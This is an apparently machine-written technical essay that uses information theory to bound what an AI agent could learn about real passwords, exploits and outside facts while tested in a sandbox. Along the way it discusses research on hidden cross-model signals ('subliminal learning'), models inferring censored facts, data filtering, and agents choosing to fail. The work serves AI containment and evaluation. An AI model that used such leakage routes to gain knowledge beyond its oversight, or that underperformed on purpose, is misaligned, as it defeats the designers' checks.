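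The causal state behind that 1 bit is just the agent's own last action. The agent has to remember this action to predict the page, but did not learn it from the environment. In an environment that responds to actions, statistical complexity measures the memory that prediction requires, and some of that memory may hold only information the agent supplied.

Directed information separates the two directions of influence. For n actions A₁, A₂, … and the observations O₁, O₂, … that follow each of them, the directed information from actions to observations is

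I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, for someone who has seen the earlier observations. The directed information from observations to actions, I(O→A), is the same sum with the roles exchanged, counting only the observations that came before each action. By a conservation law that Massey and Massey proved in 2005, the two add up to the ordinary mutual information:

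I(A;O) = I(A→O) + I(O→A).

Suppose an agent types 100 random bits and the screen echoes each one. The mutual information is 100 bits, all of it from actions to observations. Then suppose the screen shows 100 random bits and the agent types each one back at the next step. The mutual information is 99 bits, because the last bit comes too late for a reply, and all of it runs from observations to actions. Ordinary mutual information is nearly the same in both cases, although the agent received new information only in the second.

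In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use directed information to define an agent's empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence its observations, and its plasticity, which is how much its observations can influence its actions. They treat agent and environment symmetrically, as two systems exchanging signals, and prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The conservation law suggests a reason, since the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between actions and observations. If each action and each observation is a single bit, 100 steps allow at most 100 bits of mutual information, so more flow in one direction leaves less room for flow in the other.

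The definition of empowerment changed in the same way as the folder example. Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 for an agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance, and in 2011 Capdepuy used directed information to extend it to agents that respond to feedback (*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, 2026).

Plasticity measures the effect of the sandbox on the agent, but only the part that shows up in the agent's actions. An agent could read a password, keep it in memory, and go on fixing bugs exactly as it would have done anyway. The password would then contribute nothing to the directed information from observations to actions during the test. Abel and colleagues generalise directed information so that the observations and the actions can come from different periods. The designers could use this version to measure how the test week's observations influence the agent's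 actions after deployment, but they would have to wait for those actions. For a certificate, the mutual information between the password and the history is safer, because it reflects the password as soon as the agent has read it.

### What trained systems have learned

The ε-transducer describes an ideal predictor, and real networks might not predict nearly as well. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues tested this on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained it to predict sequences from Mess3, an artificial process with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach form an intricate fractal.

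Shai and colleagues fed the trained network all possible inputs and recorded its residual stream at every position. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and updates. They then looked for a linear projection from these numbers to the correct beliefs, and found a two-dimensional one in which the points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The network predicted better when the resemblance was closer. It had been trained only to predict the next symbol, not to represent beliefs.

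This is good evidence that training can bring a network close to the ideal predictor of a simple process, so the designers should not assume that real agents will stay far below the theoretical limit. But the network took no actions, and the researchers could fit the projection to correct beliefs they knew in advance. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for a sandbox with file servers and simulated colleagues.

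Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model approximates the environment's transition probabilities, which give the probability P of each next state for each state and action. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state completely, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time.

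The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as "restart the server, then open the log, then reach the login page". Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 90% of the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

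|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for a restart to work at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to work more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one at the start, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. The questioner can estimate the probability that a restart works by varying the threshold and noting where the agent switches goals. This doesn't require the agent to describe its model or the questioner to inspect it.

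Suppose a restart works half of the time. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value if the goals have 101 steps, and within 0.024 if they have 1,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still gives an estimate within 0.071 if its goals have 1,001 steps. In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and that the method could recover accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

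Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, even if it is optimal, because its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. A coding agent that works for a week on a bug report clearly cares about later results too. It also does not see the whole state of the sandbox, and its choices are usually partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result that general agents contain world models toward agents with these last two features.

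The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a lower bound on what a competent agent knows, while the ε-transducer gives an upper bound on what any agent could know about the sandbox's future from its history. The lower bound is useful to the designers mainly as a warning. An agent that does well on long tasks in an accurate copy of the company's network must know a good deal about how that network behaves, and it can use this knowledge on the real one. The theorem does not show when the agent acquired this knowledge, which may have been during training rather than in the sandbox.

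A certificate needs the upper bound because it has to rule out knowledge. The lower bound is also weakest where an exploit is most likely to be. Suppose a certain malformed request crashes the server one time in a thousand. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability of a crash. The agent's performance is then compatible with either complete ignorance or exact knowledge of the crash. Poor performance would not show ignorance either, because an agent can know how a system works and still fail at a task, or choose to fail.

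## How learnable knowledge grows with longer observation

A newly arrived agent usually has no model of the server, so it has to learn from the log both how the server works and what state it is in. How much it can learn depends on how much the designers left open, and in some environments that amount keeps growing for as long as the agent observes.

### One environment out of a short list

Suppose the designers toss a fair coin before the test. If it lands heads, the log follows the Golden Mean process, and if it lands tails, the Even process. The agent knows both processes but not the result of the toss. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, derives a limit for such mixtures:

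E ≤ Ent(choice) + the average E of the parts.

Here the limit is 1 + (0.252 + 0.918)/2 = 1.585 bits. The mixture reaches this limit because an agent can always identify the process from an endless log. For example, two 0s in a row can only come from the Even process. If the designers chose among a thousand environments instead of two, the choice would add at most 10 bits, however long the agent watched.

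An agent can learn slowly even when the limit is low. Crutchfield also mixes a log of only 1s with a log of fair coin tosses. Each has a single causal state and an excess entropy of zero, but the mixture has an excess entropy of 1 bit. The agent knows that it is watching coin tosses once it sees a 0, but no number of 1s can prove that it is watching the all-1s log. If both logs were equally likely at the start, the probability of the all-1s log is 2/3 after one 1 (the paper's figure of 3/4 is a slip) and 1,024/1,025 after ten. Each further 1 changes the prediction slightly, so the mixture has infinitely many causal states.

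The transient information of a mixture can be much larger than that of its parts. For an equal mixture of a constant log and one that alternates between 0 and 1, the parts average 0.5, but the mixture has 2.19. The difference arises because the agent needs time to work out which log it is watching.

### Three kinds of growth

Designers rarely pick from a short list. A failure rate, for example, can be any number between 0 and 1. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, ask how much a stretch of n observations reveals about the entire future. In terms of the entropy curve, the answer is

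predictive information = H(n) − hn.

The predictive information in n observations is the sum of the amounts by which the first n estimates of the entropy rate exceed its true value. Nothing the agent keeps from those observations can hold more information than this about later entries in the log. As n grows, predictive information approaches the excess entropy, which may be infinite.

Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins each. A spin is a tiny magnet that points up or down, so a chain of spins is a sequence of binary symbols. The coupling between two spins sets how strongly they tend to align. The entropy curves of all three chains looked like straight lines, but the chains differed once the researchers subtracted the straight part, hn:

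- With one fixed coupling between neighbours, the remainder was constant. Only the last spin helps to predict the next one.
- With a coupling between neighbours that the researchers redrew at random every 400,000 spins, the remainder grew as the logarithm of n. A longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current coupling.
- With random couplings between distant spins as well, the remainder grew as a power of n. A longer stretch also reveals weaker couplings over longer distances, so there is always something new to learn.

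Predictive information always grows more slowly than n, the length of the log. The total information in a random log grows in proportion to n, so the share that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose the server's checks fail independently with a fixed probability θ, which the designers picked at random between 0 and 1. The agent can estimate θ from the share of checks that failed, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of checks. The agent therefore knows about ½ log₂ n binary digits of θ. After a million checks, the error is around 0.001, and the agent knows about ten digits.

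Bialek and colleagues derive the same law for K unknown parameters. In outline:

1. The designers draw the K parameters from some distribution before the test. The agent knows this distribution and starts with it as its belief.
2. Each observation is evidence against wrong values of the parameters. After n observations, the weight of a wrong value has fallen, relative to the true one, by a factor of about e^(−nD). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions of the two values differ.
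3. Close to the true value, D grows as the square of the distance. The values that are still plausible after n observations therefore lie within a distance proportional to 1/√n.
4. In K dimensions, these values make up a share of the original possibilities proportional to n^(−K/2). Narrowing the possibilities down to a share s gives log₂(1/s) bits, so

predictive information ≈ (K/2) log₂ n + a constant.

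Ten parameters and a million observations give 5 × 19.9, or about 100 bits, before adding the constant. A billion observations would add only about 50 bits more. The constant depends on the starting distribution and on how strongly the parameters affect the observations. For the single failure rate θ it is about −0.6, so a million checks give 9.4 bits instead of 10. The log of those checks contains about 721,000 bits, almost all of them noise.

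In this example, the predictive information equals the mutual information between the log and θ. If the designers copied θ from a real server, the agent has learned 9.4 bits about the outside world. So the logarithmic law can limit what an agent learns about an outside fact if the log depends on that fact only through a few fixed parameters.

### When counting parameters misleads

K has to be the number of parameters that separately affect the log. For example, if two settings affect the log only through their product, they count as one parameter.

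The logarithmic law can also take a very long time to appear. Bialek and colleagues give an example with one unknown parameter, α, which sets how rapidly a wavy probability curve oscillates. If α can be very large, some wrong value will produce a curve so wavy that its peaks fall on almost all the data so far. The agent learns little until it has enough data to rule out such accidental fits, and then it can improve suddenly. The derivation above ignores this effect, which can only make the predictive information look too large, so the omission is safe for designers who want an upper limit. But a week without progress does not show that the agent will learn nothing in the next week.

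Learnable knowledge typically grows as a power of n when the number of parameters is not fixed. Suppose an agent learns how the server's response times are distributed by sorting them into bins, and it uses finer bins as it collects more data. With K bins, the nth observation adds about K/(2n ln 2) bits. If the number of bins grows as √n, these contributions add up to about 1,400 bits after a million observations, compared with 100 bits for ten fixed parameters. But if the number of bins grew as fast as the data, each bin would contain too few observations for the agent to learn anything about the future.

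### The learning curve

The growth of predictive information also determines how fast predictions can improve. The learning curve is

Λ(n) = h(n+1) − h,

which is the overestimate that remains after n observations.

Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, extend the logarithmic law to observations that depend on one another. Bialek and colleagues had already argued that the law still holds in this case if there are no long-range correlations once the parameters are known. Morawski and colleagues prove it for stationary processes with weak dependence and a smooth family of models. They also derive the learning curve for K unknown parameters:

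Λ(n) ≈ K/(2n).

The unit here is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If the environment has ten unknown parameters, an agent that has seen a million observations is only about 0.000007 bits more uncertain about the next one than an agent that knows the parameters exactly.

Their bound on prediction error uses the loss, which is a predictor's average surprise at the next observation. For any predictor that sees only the last n observations,

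lowest achievable loss ≤ the predictor's loss − Λ(n).

This is because the lowest achievable loss is h, and a predictor with such a short memory cannot get below h + Λ(n). The inequality shows that predictors with longer memories can do better by at least Λ(n). A certificate requires an upper bound on that improvement, which the inequality does not give, so the designers have to calculate h itself from the interface.

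Morawski and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data. In one experiment, each observation was a scaled-down average of the previous 5 or 10 observations, plus noise. The estimated learning curve dropped to nearly zero at the correct length. In another, they generated ten million spins and redrew the coupling between neighbours after every block of 10,000. From the learning curve at n = 10, they estimated the number of unknown parameters as 0.958, close to the true value of 1. When they kept the same coupling for the whole sequence, the estimate fell to 0.072, as expected when there is nothing left to learn about the coupling.

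Morawski and colleagues' estimates of the lowest achievable loss were worse. With blocks of 10,000 spins, they estimated it at 0.372 nats, while two neural networks reached losses of 0.485 and 0.487. The true limit follows from the distribution of the couplings and is about 0.46 nats, or slightly more for a predictor given at most 19 spins, as these networks were. The estimate was therefore too low, and the networks were close to the best possible loss. Morawski and colleagues had taken the gap between their estimate and the networks' losses to mean that the networks were predicting poorly.

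Estimating predictive information from samples was also difficult. For a periodic process whose true value was 12 nats, five neural estimators gave values between 1.7 and 4.5. A designer who relied on them would have greatly underestimated how much an agent could learn.

### An endless text of facts

The designers cannot tell from a number of bits how many separate facts the agent knows. Suppose a status page in the sandbox shows one line a minute, each giving one setting of one machine, such as "backups on machine 17 are on". The settings never change, the number of machines is unlimited, and some machines appear much more often than others.

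This is an example of a Santa Fe process. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, defines it as an endless sequence of pairs, each containing a number k and a bit z_k. One can read each pair as a statement that fact k equals z_k, and the sequence as a text. A coin toss sets each z_k to 0 or 1 before the text begins. The number k in each statement is then drawn at random, with probability proportional to 1/k^α for some α greater than 1. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar rule, known as Zipf's law.

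For a reader who remembers earlier statements, a fact's value adds 1 bit of surprise the first time the fact appears and none when it is repeated. The entropy of n statements is therefore the entropy of n random choices of k, plus 1 bit for each different fact that appears. The first part grows in proportion to n, so it drops out of the predictive information, leaving the expected number of different facts in the text.

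If α = 2, fact k has a probability of about 0.61/k². Fact 1 appears in 61% of the statements, fact 10 in 0.6%, and fact 1,000 in about one out of 1.6 million. In a text of n statements, fact k appears about 0.61n/k² times on average, which falls to one at k ≈ 0.78√n. A reader will have seen most facts with k well below this value and few with k far above it. Adding up each fact's chance of having appeared gives an average of about 1.38√n different facts, or 140 in a week at one statement a minute. A million statements have a total entropy of about 2.4 million bits and contain about 1,400 different facts.

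Dębowski uses a stricter count, the number of facts the reader knows in order before the first gap. For a million statements, this is about 400. He proves that for any α it grows roughly as n^(1/α), so for α = 2 it also grows roughly as the square root of the text's length.

These numbers are for an agent that only reads. If the agent could choose which machine to look up, it could learn a new fact every minute, or 10,080 facts in a week instead of 140.

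### The theorem about facts and words

In the Santa Fe process, the facts are random, so Shannon's measures can count them. A real password, however, is a fixed string. If the facts are fixed, anyone who knows the exact probabilities of the text already knows every fact, and the mutual information between the facts and the text is zero. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity. It assumes that the sequence of facts is algorithmically random, which means that, for some constant c and every k, any program that prints the first k facts is at least k − c bits long.

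A computable reader is any program that takes a text and a number k and guesses fact k. Let U be the average position of the reader's first wrong guess. Dębowski gives the inequality

U − 6 log U − c ≤ (average Kolmogorov complexity of the text) − Ent(text),

where c is a constant that depends on the reader. The right-hand side is the redundancy. It measures how much longer the shortest description of the text is, on average, than it would be for someone who knew the text's probabilities.

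The proof has two steps. First, the text and the reader's program together produce about U facts, and nothing much shorter than U bits can do that. The text must therefore contain about U bits of information about the facts, apart from the small terms 6 log U and c. Second, describing the text takes at least Ent(text) bits on average, even with a list of all the facts. The list can therefore shorten the description by no more than the redundancy, and the text cannot contain more information about the facts than that.

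The inequality holds however long the reader computes, so it covers agents of any intelligence. But c is roughly the length of the reader's program, which may already contain facts. A reader with a built-in list of a million facts can recite them without looking at the text. An AI agent's program includes its trained weights, which can take up trillions of bits. With c that large, the inequality is too weak to rule anything out, unless the designers know that the weights do not contain the facts.

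Dębowski shows that if a program can calculate the text's probabilities, the redundancy is also limited to at most 2 log n plus a constant roughly equal to the program's length. A self-contained sandbox is such a program, so the agent cannot recover many more independent facts than the sandbox's files can hold. This limit is too high to be useful for a sandbox with gigabytes of files.

The full theorem compares how fast different quantities grow. If a quantity grows roughly as n^β, its exponent is β, and if it grows only logarithmically, its exponent is 0. For stationary texts with a finite alphabet and a positive entropy rate, the exponents are in this order:

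facts ≤ redundancy ≤ mutual information ≤ distinct words.

The mutual information here is between two consecutive stretches of the text, each n symbols long. The Santa Fe process shows why this mutual information grows as fast as the redundancy. With α = 2, a stretch of a million statements contains about 1,380 different facts, and two such stretches together contain about 1,950. The two stretches share about 810 facts, so their mutual information is about 810 bits. If both stretches are a hundred times longer, the fact counts and the mutual information are ten times larger.

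The theorem's "words" are short strings of symbols, not dictionary words, and a statistical analysis of the text determines their length. A compression program can use one stretch to predict the next by counting how often each string occurs, and each count takes at most about log n bits. The mutual information is therefore at most roughly the number of different strings times log n.

For a Markov process of order R with D different symbols, Dębowski gives a more explicit limit on the mutual information between two stretches of n symbols each, about D^(R+1) log₂(n+1) bits. In a binary log where each symbol depends only on the previous three, two stretches of a million symbols each share at most about 320 bits. The facts exponent of such a Markov process is zero.

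An auditor can count strings in a real transcript, but nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Dębowski counted strings in 35 plays by Shakespeare and found that their number grew in steps, roughly as a power of the text's length, but not when he shuffled the characters at random. He suspects that natural language also conveys facts at a power-law rate, but calls this a weak inference because a text can contain many words and few facts. For natural language, the exponents for both mutual information and words are about 0.8.

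### Why the theorem cannot certify a single fact

The theorem covers only facts that are independent and persistent. A setting that the reader could deduce from other settings does not count as a separate fact, because it is not independent. A fact is persistent if it keeps recurring in the text, always with the same value, so a password that appears in only one line does not qualify.

The comparison of exponents also applies only to texts that grow without limit, so any finite number of facts has no effect on it. Suppose the sandbox revealed a million passwords on the first day and nothing afterwards. The number of facts the agent knows would stop growing, so its exponent would be zero. The inequality for U does apply to finite texts, but to use it the designers would need to know the constant c and the Kolmogorov complexity of the text. The exponents can give the designers an idea of how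 the risk grows when they plan a longer test.

### From facts to scaling laws

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of the amount of text in its training data, and also as a power of its number of parameters. These regularities are known as neural scaling laws. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives limits on them from the statistics of the text:

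1. By Zipf's law, a few words are very common and most are rare.
2. New words therefore keep appearing, and the number of different words grows as a power β of the text's length (Heaps' law).
3. If each new word brings some new information, as each new fact does in the Santa Fe process, the predictive information also grows at least as fast as n^β (Hilberg's hypothesis).
4. A model that has read only n words lacks the information that it has not yet come across, so its loss cannot fall too quickly as n grows.

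The Santa Fe process with α = 2 gives a numerical example of the last step. After n statements, the chance that the next one is about a new fact is about 0.69/√n, and each new fact adds 1 bit to the reader's loss. After a million statements, the expected loss from new facts is still about 0.0007 bits per statement, nearly a hundred times the loss from ten unknown parameters.

In general, the loss above h falls no faster than n^(−(1−β)). For a model with N parameters, it falls no faster than N^(−(1−β)/β), if N fairly measures how much information the model can store. Hutter and later Michaud and colleagues had already derived scaling laws with these exponents for the Santa Fe process. Dębowski turns the exponents into upper limits for more general processes. He also gives a limit for computing power but calls its justification fragile.

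With β = 0.8, the limits are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters in large language models. Both values are within the limits, but the Santa Fe process predicts that parameters have the larger exponent, and here they have the smaller one. Later experiments agree with the predicted order, although the measured exponents vary a lot between studies. The match is therefore rough, and it does not prove that language consists of independent facts.

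It is still a good reason to expect power-law growth in a sandbox full of real documents. Doubling the length of such a test would add only half a bit of predictive information per unknown parameter under the logarithmic law, but would increase the total by about 74% under a power law with an exponent of 0.8.

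## Facts about the outside world, and what the agent already knows

Predictive information counts everything that helps the agent predict the sandbox, whether or not it is true of anything else. An agent reading the status page's endless list of machine settings learns roughly 140 facts in a week. If coin tosses inside the sandbox decide the settings, those facts are all about machines that do not exist. If the designers copied the settings from the company's live servers, they are facts about the outside world. To someone who does not know the live settings, the page shows the same things with the same probabilities in both cases, so nothing calculated from the interface alone can distinguish them. Dębowski accepts that his theorem on facts and words also counts facts regardless of what they are about.

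### A secret that appears once

An outside fact can also reach the agent without adding structure, as it did when the status log relayed an encryption key by mistake. Let W be that key, which is 128 random bits long, and suppose the log continues with coin tosses after the last bit. The excess entropy is zero, although the agent has the whole key after about two hours. Rosas and colleagues prove that an interface needs only one state if and only if the probability of each observation depends only on the current action. The log meets this condition, so its ε-transducer has a single causal state, which contains the histories for all possible keys.

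Now suppose the log repeats the key forever. The entropy of a block grows by one bit per symbol up to 128 bits and then stops, so the excess entropy and the statistical complexity are both 128 bits. The agent still learns exactly 128 bits about W. If the sandbox makes up its own random string instead of using the key, the structure stays the same and the leak disappears:

| What the log shows | Excess entropy (bits) | Information about W (bits) |
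|---|---|---|
| The key once, then coin tosses | 0 | 128 |
| The key, over and over | 128 | 128 |
| A made-up random string, over and over | 128 | 0 |
| Coin tosses only | 0 | 0 |

The ε-transducer keeps only what helps with prediction, but Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use knowledge in other ways. They define retrodictive beliefs as the probabilities of the environment's possible starting states given everything that has happened since. Suppose the robot with four cards moves them until it has seen all four, then shuffles them. The ε-transducer discards the old order because it no longer helps predict anything. But the robot can still remember that order, which has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If someone had arranged the cards to encode an outside fact, the robot would now know that fact.

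Rosas and colleagues calculate both kinds of belief from one table, which gives the joint probability of each pair of starting and current states for a given history. Adding up the entries for each current state gives the predictive belief, and adding them up for each starting state gives the retrodictive one. They propose using retrodiction to trace how an undesirable outcome arose. Designers whose world model includes W in its starting state could use the same table to calculate what a history reveals about W.

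The designers could also make the ε-transducer keep track of W by adding an imaginary last step in which the sandbox displays W. Two histories then share a causal state only if they also give the same probabilities for W, so the causal state holds as much information about W as the whole history does. This requires the designers to know how W affects the sandbox.

### The bound through the environment's program

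In the worst case, all the randomness in a sandbox comes from outside facts, as it did with the key. The interface alone therefore guarantees no bound tighter than the total entropy of what the agent sees. For a log that adds one binary symbol a minute, this is at most 10,080 bits in a week. For a sandbox with a file server and colleagues who send many messages, it could be billions. To get a tighter bound, the designers have to look at where the observations come from.

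Apart from the agent's own actions, everything the sandbox shows comes from three sources: its program G, including all its files; the inputs X that reach it during the test; and its random seeds R. An agent that starts with no information about W chooses its actions from what it has already seen, perhaps with some coin tosses of its own, so its actions bring in nothing new about W. By the data processing inequality,

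I(W;H) ≤ I(W;G,X,R),

where the right-hand side is the information that all three sources together give about W. This bound holds for every such agent, and the amount of structure in the environment does not appear in it. The chain rule splits it into parts that the designers can examine separately:

I(W;G,X,R) = I(W;G) + I(W;X|G) + I(W;R|G,X).

The seeds give the agent no information about the outside world if the designers draw them independently of everything else. But if a developer reuses the seed that generated the live network's keys, every "random" choice in the sandbox becomes evidence about those keys. Any inputs to the environment can also carry such information. These include messages from a staff member playing a simulated colleague, and unintended inputs such as delays in reading a shared disk.

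The remaining source to consider is the program. Suppose a two-kilobyte program invents a company with 500 employees and uses coin tosses to give each of them ten habits. The agent could spend the week learning 5,000 bits about these habits without learning anything about the outside world from them. It might still learn something from the program's design, since a person wrote it and may have borrowed the names and working hours from the real company. The program is 16,000 bits long, so the agent can learn at most 16,000 bits about outside facts, plus whatever it can see of the software that runs the program. But 16,000 bits is enough for 125 keys of 128 bits each. The program's length therefore rarely gives a useful bound, and the designers need a reason to think that the program does not depend on W.

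If the administrator picks the password at random after the designers have finished the sandbox, its program cannot depend on the password. The choice has to be truly random, though. Suppose there are 1,024 possible passwords, and half of the time the administrator derives the new one from the old one by a simple rule. If the old password is in a file in the sandbox, that file gives about 4 bits of information about the new one, and an agent that knows the administrator's habit can guess right half of the time.

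The designers can leave a password out of the sandbox, but not the things they want to test the agent on. If the sandbox contains the same compression library as the live servers, the sandbox's program determines every flaw in that library, so the bound does not rule out the agent learning all of them. Adding noise reduces what the agent can learn, but it also makes the sandbox less realistic. Suppose the live network has 300 yes-or-no settings, each equally likely to be on or off. An exact copy contains 300 bits about them. If the designers flip each setting with 11% probability, the copy contains about 150 bits, but about 33 settings are wrong.

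### The one-time pad

So far, the agent has started with no information about W. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, a harmless-looking bit gave away a secret to an agent that already knew whether the two matched. That example is the smallest case of the one-time pad, an encryption method in which the sender adds a random key to the message. Suppose W is a four-digit door code, K is a random four-digit key, and a file in the sandbox contains Y, the sum of W and K, digit by digit and without carrying. If W is 7291 and K is 4586, then Y is 1777.

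An agent that sees only Y learns nothing about the code, because each of the 10,000 possible codes fits exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. An agent that came across K in its training data can subtract it from Y and read off the code. If all codes are equally likely,

I(W;Y) = 0, but I(W;Y|K) = log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

An agent that remembers only two digits of K learns 6.6 bits about the door code. If the company encrypts two door codes with the same key, even an agent without the key learns 13.3 bits about the pair, because subtracting one encrypted code from the other gives the difference between the real ones.

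If K now stands for everything the agent knew at the start, the bound through the program takes the conditional form

I(W;H|K) ≤ I(W;G,X,R|K).

But nobody has a list of everything a large language model knows. If K could be anything, the guarantee is again no better than the total entropy of what the agent sees, because any random-looking file might be a message encrypted with a one-time pad whose key the agent already knows.

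The designers do not need to know K if the administrator picks the password at random after the agent's training has ended and the sandbox is finished, and no inputs reach the sandbox afterwards. The password is then independent of the program, the seeds and the agent's knowledge taken together, so the conditional bound is zero whatever the agent knows. Independence from each one separately would not be enough, because in the one-time pad W is independent of K and of Y, but not of the two combined. This method works for passwords because the company can change them, but it does not work for a flaw in deployed software, because the flaw and public discussion of similar flaws may have existed long before the agent's training.

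A bound on learning during the test also leaves out whatever the agent knew before it. The agent's total information about W is

I(W;H,K) = I(W;K) + I(W;H|K),

and the bound limits only the last term. An agent that arrives knowing the password satisfies even a bound of zero. Or suppose the agent arrives with 9 of the 10 bits of a password and learns the last one in the sandbox. It then knows the password with certainty, although the same single bit would leave an agent with no prior knowledge mostly guessing.

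### Hints that models can combine

Language models can combine what they already know with new data in this way. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a censored fact from hints scattered across many training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on the distances between well-known cities and five cities identified only by code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They added noise to the distances and used only well-known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model could not just pick a close neighbour. After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the model named the city correctly 56% of the time on average, although no document had named it and the model could not write out any reasoning before answering.

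Here, Y is the distances and K is the geography the model learned in its original training. A reader who had never heard of Paris might work out where City 50337 lies but could not name it.

In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on flips of a coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence. The researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave for each bias, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. An auditor could not have prevented this by deleting a revealing document, because no single flip reveals the bias.

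The models were unreliable, however. In a third experiment, they failed to learn some of the more complicated mathematical functions. GPT-3.5 also did much worse when it read up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of training on them, and it essentially failed the city task. An agent in a sandbox also usually reads its observations and does not train on them, but designers should not base a bound on these failures. GPT-3.5 is an old, weak model, and the researchers did not let it reason in writing about the examples, as current agents routinely do. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, so the prompt had more than enough information for a better reasoner.

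### Signals that depend on the reader

Models can also pick up things from data that look meaningless to a human auditor. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, say, wolves, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
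2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%. When they removed the standard opening instructions used in the student's fine-tuning, the share was only 13%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that the effect is fragile.

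Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. A run passed their test if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on number lists from a model with no special preference. When the teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of runs passed, and in those runs the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of runs passed, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

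So the same list of numbers can affect one student model strongly and another hardly at all. The student's weights act somewhat like the key to a one-time pad. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing that teacher and student must have the same starting weights and that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) also attributes the effect to shared starting weights, based on results from a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

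Tang and colleagues' results count against a strict version of this view. Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures. Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that kept only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers, and between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models. Part of the signal is therefore in number frequencies that any reader could count, whereas text encrypted with a one-time pad contains no information about the message for a reader without the key.

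This gives the designers reason for caution if the simulated colleagues run on the same model as the agent, especially if the developers later train the agent on transcripts of the test. But these experiments transferred preferences rather than passwords, and did so by changing the student's weights, so they are only weak evidence about an agent that just reads what its colleagues write.

### Limiting what the agent knows beforehand

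If the designers cannot list what the agent knows, its developers could try to keep certain things out of its training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. These models did far worse than the others on questions about the removed subject and about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

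However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. In terms of the formula above, filtering reduces I(W;K), the agent's prior information, but not I(W;H|K), the information it can gain during the test. It may even increase the latter, because an agent that knows less has more left to learn. If a sandbox contains a paper with the filtered knowledge, the agent can use that knowledge for as long as it remembers the paper.

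The study also shows how hard it is to measure what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues started from a multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest of four answers scores 46%, so they had to remove many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, and the models' scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

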